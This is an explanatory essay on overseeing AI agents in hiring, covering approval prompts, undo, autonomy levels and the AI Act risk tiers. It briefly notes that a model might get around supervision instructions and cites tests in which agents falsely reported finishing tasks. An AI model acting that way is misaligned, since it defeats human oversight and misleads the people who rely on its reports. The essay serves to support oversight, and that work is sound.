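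Nobody can approve every step an agent takes. At 50 steps for each of 300 applications, the recruiter would face 15,000 prompts, which would take 83 hours at 20 seconds each. Approving only the 294 rejections would take about 15 hours at three minutes each. That is a lot of work for one vacancy, but a person would look at each application before the employer rejected it.

Nannini and colleagues suggest pausing only the actions that depend on the one awaiting approval, so that the rest of the task can continue. The agent could then keep booking interviews while the rejections wait. This is efficient for the employer, but by the time the recruiter overturns a rejection, the agent may have filled the last interview slot. To prevent this, the software would have to treat the two actions as connected because they compete for the same slots, even if neither uses the other's data.

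Interrupting an agent stops only the actions it has not yet taken. A recruiter who stops it after 150 rejections spares the other 144 applicants, but still has to find out what went wrong with the first 150. Undo can reverse past actions, though often only in the record. The manager can put an interview back in his calendar with one click, but that doesn't help the applicant if she has accepted another job in the meantime. Holding outgoing rejections for a day would be a more dependable form of undo, because the recruiter could withdraw one before anybody had read it.

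All these controls should sit outside the model, according to Nannini and colleagues. A model might not follow an instruction to ask before rejecting anyone, especially if its training rewarded it for getting around supervision. Software that blocks the sending function until a person clicks is safer. Limiting permissions also helps, since an agent that only summarises email doesn't need permission to send it. Limited permissions wouldn't have prevented the cancelled interviews, though, because an assistant that manages a diary has to be able to cancel meetings.

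The people in charge also need to see what the agent did. Nannini and colleagues cite tests by Shapira and colleagues in which agents reported that they had finished tasks when they had not. A recruiter who reads only the agent's summary might therefore approve unfinished work.

The AI Act requires this kind of oversight only for high-risk systems, and only as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The recruiting agent's provider would have to consider it, but the assistant's provider could choose whether to offer it. The applicants would have none of the controls in either case. They would still need a way to object, and they may know things that nobody else does, such as that they never withdrew.

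### Levels of autonomy and agent profiles

Some researchers classify agents by how they work instead of what they are for. Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang, in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), distinguish five levels according to the user's role. In hiring, they might look like this:

1. **Operator:** the recruiter directs the work and asks the agent for help with particular tasks.
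2. **Collaborator:** the recruiter and the agent plan together and share the work.
3. **Consultant:** the agent leads and asks the recruiter for her preferences and expertise.
4. **Approver:** the agent works alone but asks for consent to risky or specified actions, such as rejections.
5. **Observer:** the recruiter can watch the agent and stop it, but has no other part in the work.

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice separate from ability, so a very capable agent can still ask for approval. They propose "autonomy certificates", in which an independent body would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate in a given setting. A regulator could use these to allow a recruiting agent at level 4 but not at level 5, a distinction that the AI Act's high-risk tier doesn't make. The certifying body would need good evidence, but developers publish little of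 it. Nannini and colleagues note that in a 2025 index of 30 agents, fewer than 10% of developers reported external safety evaluations.

The levels describe the relationship between an agent and its user, so they are little help in assessing the applicant's position. The applicant might have no way to contest a rejection even at level 1, where the recruiter directs everything, while an employer using a level 5 agent could still give every rejected applicant a prompt review by a person. Autonomy corresponds roughly to the control component of the German dependence matrix, but not to redress.

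In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel profile AI agents by their autonomy, efficacy (how far they can affect their environment), goal complexity and generality. The personal assistant is more general than the recruiting agent because it might book a flight and then cancel an interview, but the recruiting agent affects many more strangers.

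A profile shows such differences, which a single score would hide. Efficacy is the closest of the four properties to an agent's reach, but two agents with equal power to act may affect very different numbers of people. Nannini and colleagues mention an OECD proposal that includes the scale of impact, along with autonomy, adaptiveness and field of use. None of these schemes treats reversibility as a separate dimension, perhaps because it belongs to an action more than to an agent. The assistant can easily reverse a change to a private to-do list, but not a message that somebody has read.

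### Both agents on the agency-loss matrix

The table places the two agents on Krafft, Zweig and König's matrix. The first row shows possible harm, and the rows below it show the four factors behind agency loss. The classes are estimates. The assistant has one column for its user and another for the applicants because their positions are so different.

| Criterion | Recruiting agent, for candidates | Assistant, for its user | Assistant, for the two applicants |
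|---|---|---|---|
| Possible harm | High: access to work for many people | Usually low: a muddled diary | High: a lost chance of a job |
| Choice and switching | Little | Plenty | None |
| Ability to judge the output | Very limited | Fairly good | Very limited: the cancellation looks deliberate |
| Unpredictability from complexity | High | High | High |
| Full automation | Yes | Depends on the settings | Yes |
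| Likely class | 2 or 3 | 0 or 1 | 2 or 3 |

The recruiting agent fits the tiers reasonably well. Krafft and colleagues put an ordinary tool for selecting applicants in Class 2. The agent reaches more people, is harder to predict and acts without a recruiter, which moves it towards Class 3. In that class, auditors must be able to trace individual decisions, so a rejected applicant might find out which of the 50 steps went wrong. But Class 3 may also exclude models that people can't interpret, which could rule out most agents because they use large language models. A strict regulator might have to prohibit the agent or drop the requirement that would help applicants most.

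The personal assistant doesn't fit into a single class. Its user chose it, can see most of what it does and can switch to a competitor, but the applicants had no say in the choice. Krafft and colleagues allow for people who have no contract with the operator, but a regulator can count them only if it knows who they are, and for the assistant they could be anyone in the user's address book.

Classifying assistants by their worst case would put almost every one with an email account in Class 2 or above, while classifying them by their typical task would put them all near the bottom and miss harm that is rare per task but frequent overall. If a million people each gave an assistant 20 tasks a day, and one task in 100,000 seriously harmed somebody else, there would be 200 such cases every day. These might involve job interviews, medical appointments and unpaid bills, so the people affected would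 have little reason to suspect a common cause.

Nannini and colleagues propose avoiding this problem by grading each action as it comes up. They would arrange actions in a hierarchy of fields, processes, types of decision and individual actions, then grade each action by its place in the hierarchy and by live information, such as the model's confidence. Cancelling lunch could then go ahead automatically, while cancelling a job interview would need approval. But the software has to recognise the interview. A calendar entry may contain only a first name and a time, and an assistant that mistakes it for a routine meeting will also underestimate the risk of cancelling it.

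A cruder rule might work better. The assistant could ask for approval before cancelling any meeting with someone outside the company, and show the original invitation with the request. It wouldn't need to identify the meeting's purpose. The manager would have to answer more prompts, but he would have seen the words "job interview" before the assistant wrote to the applicants to cancel.
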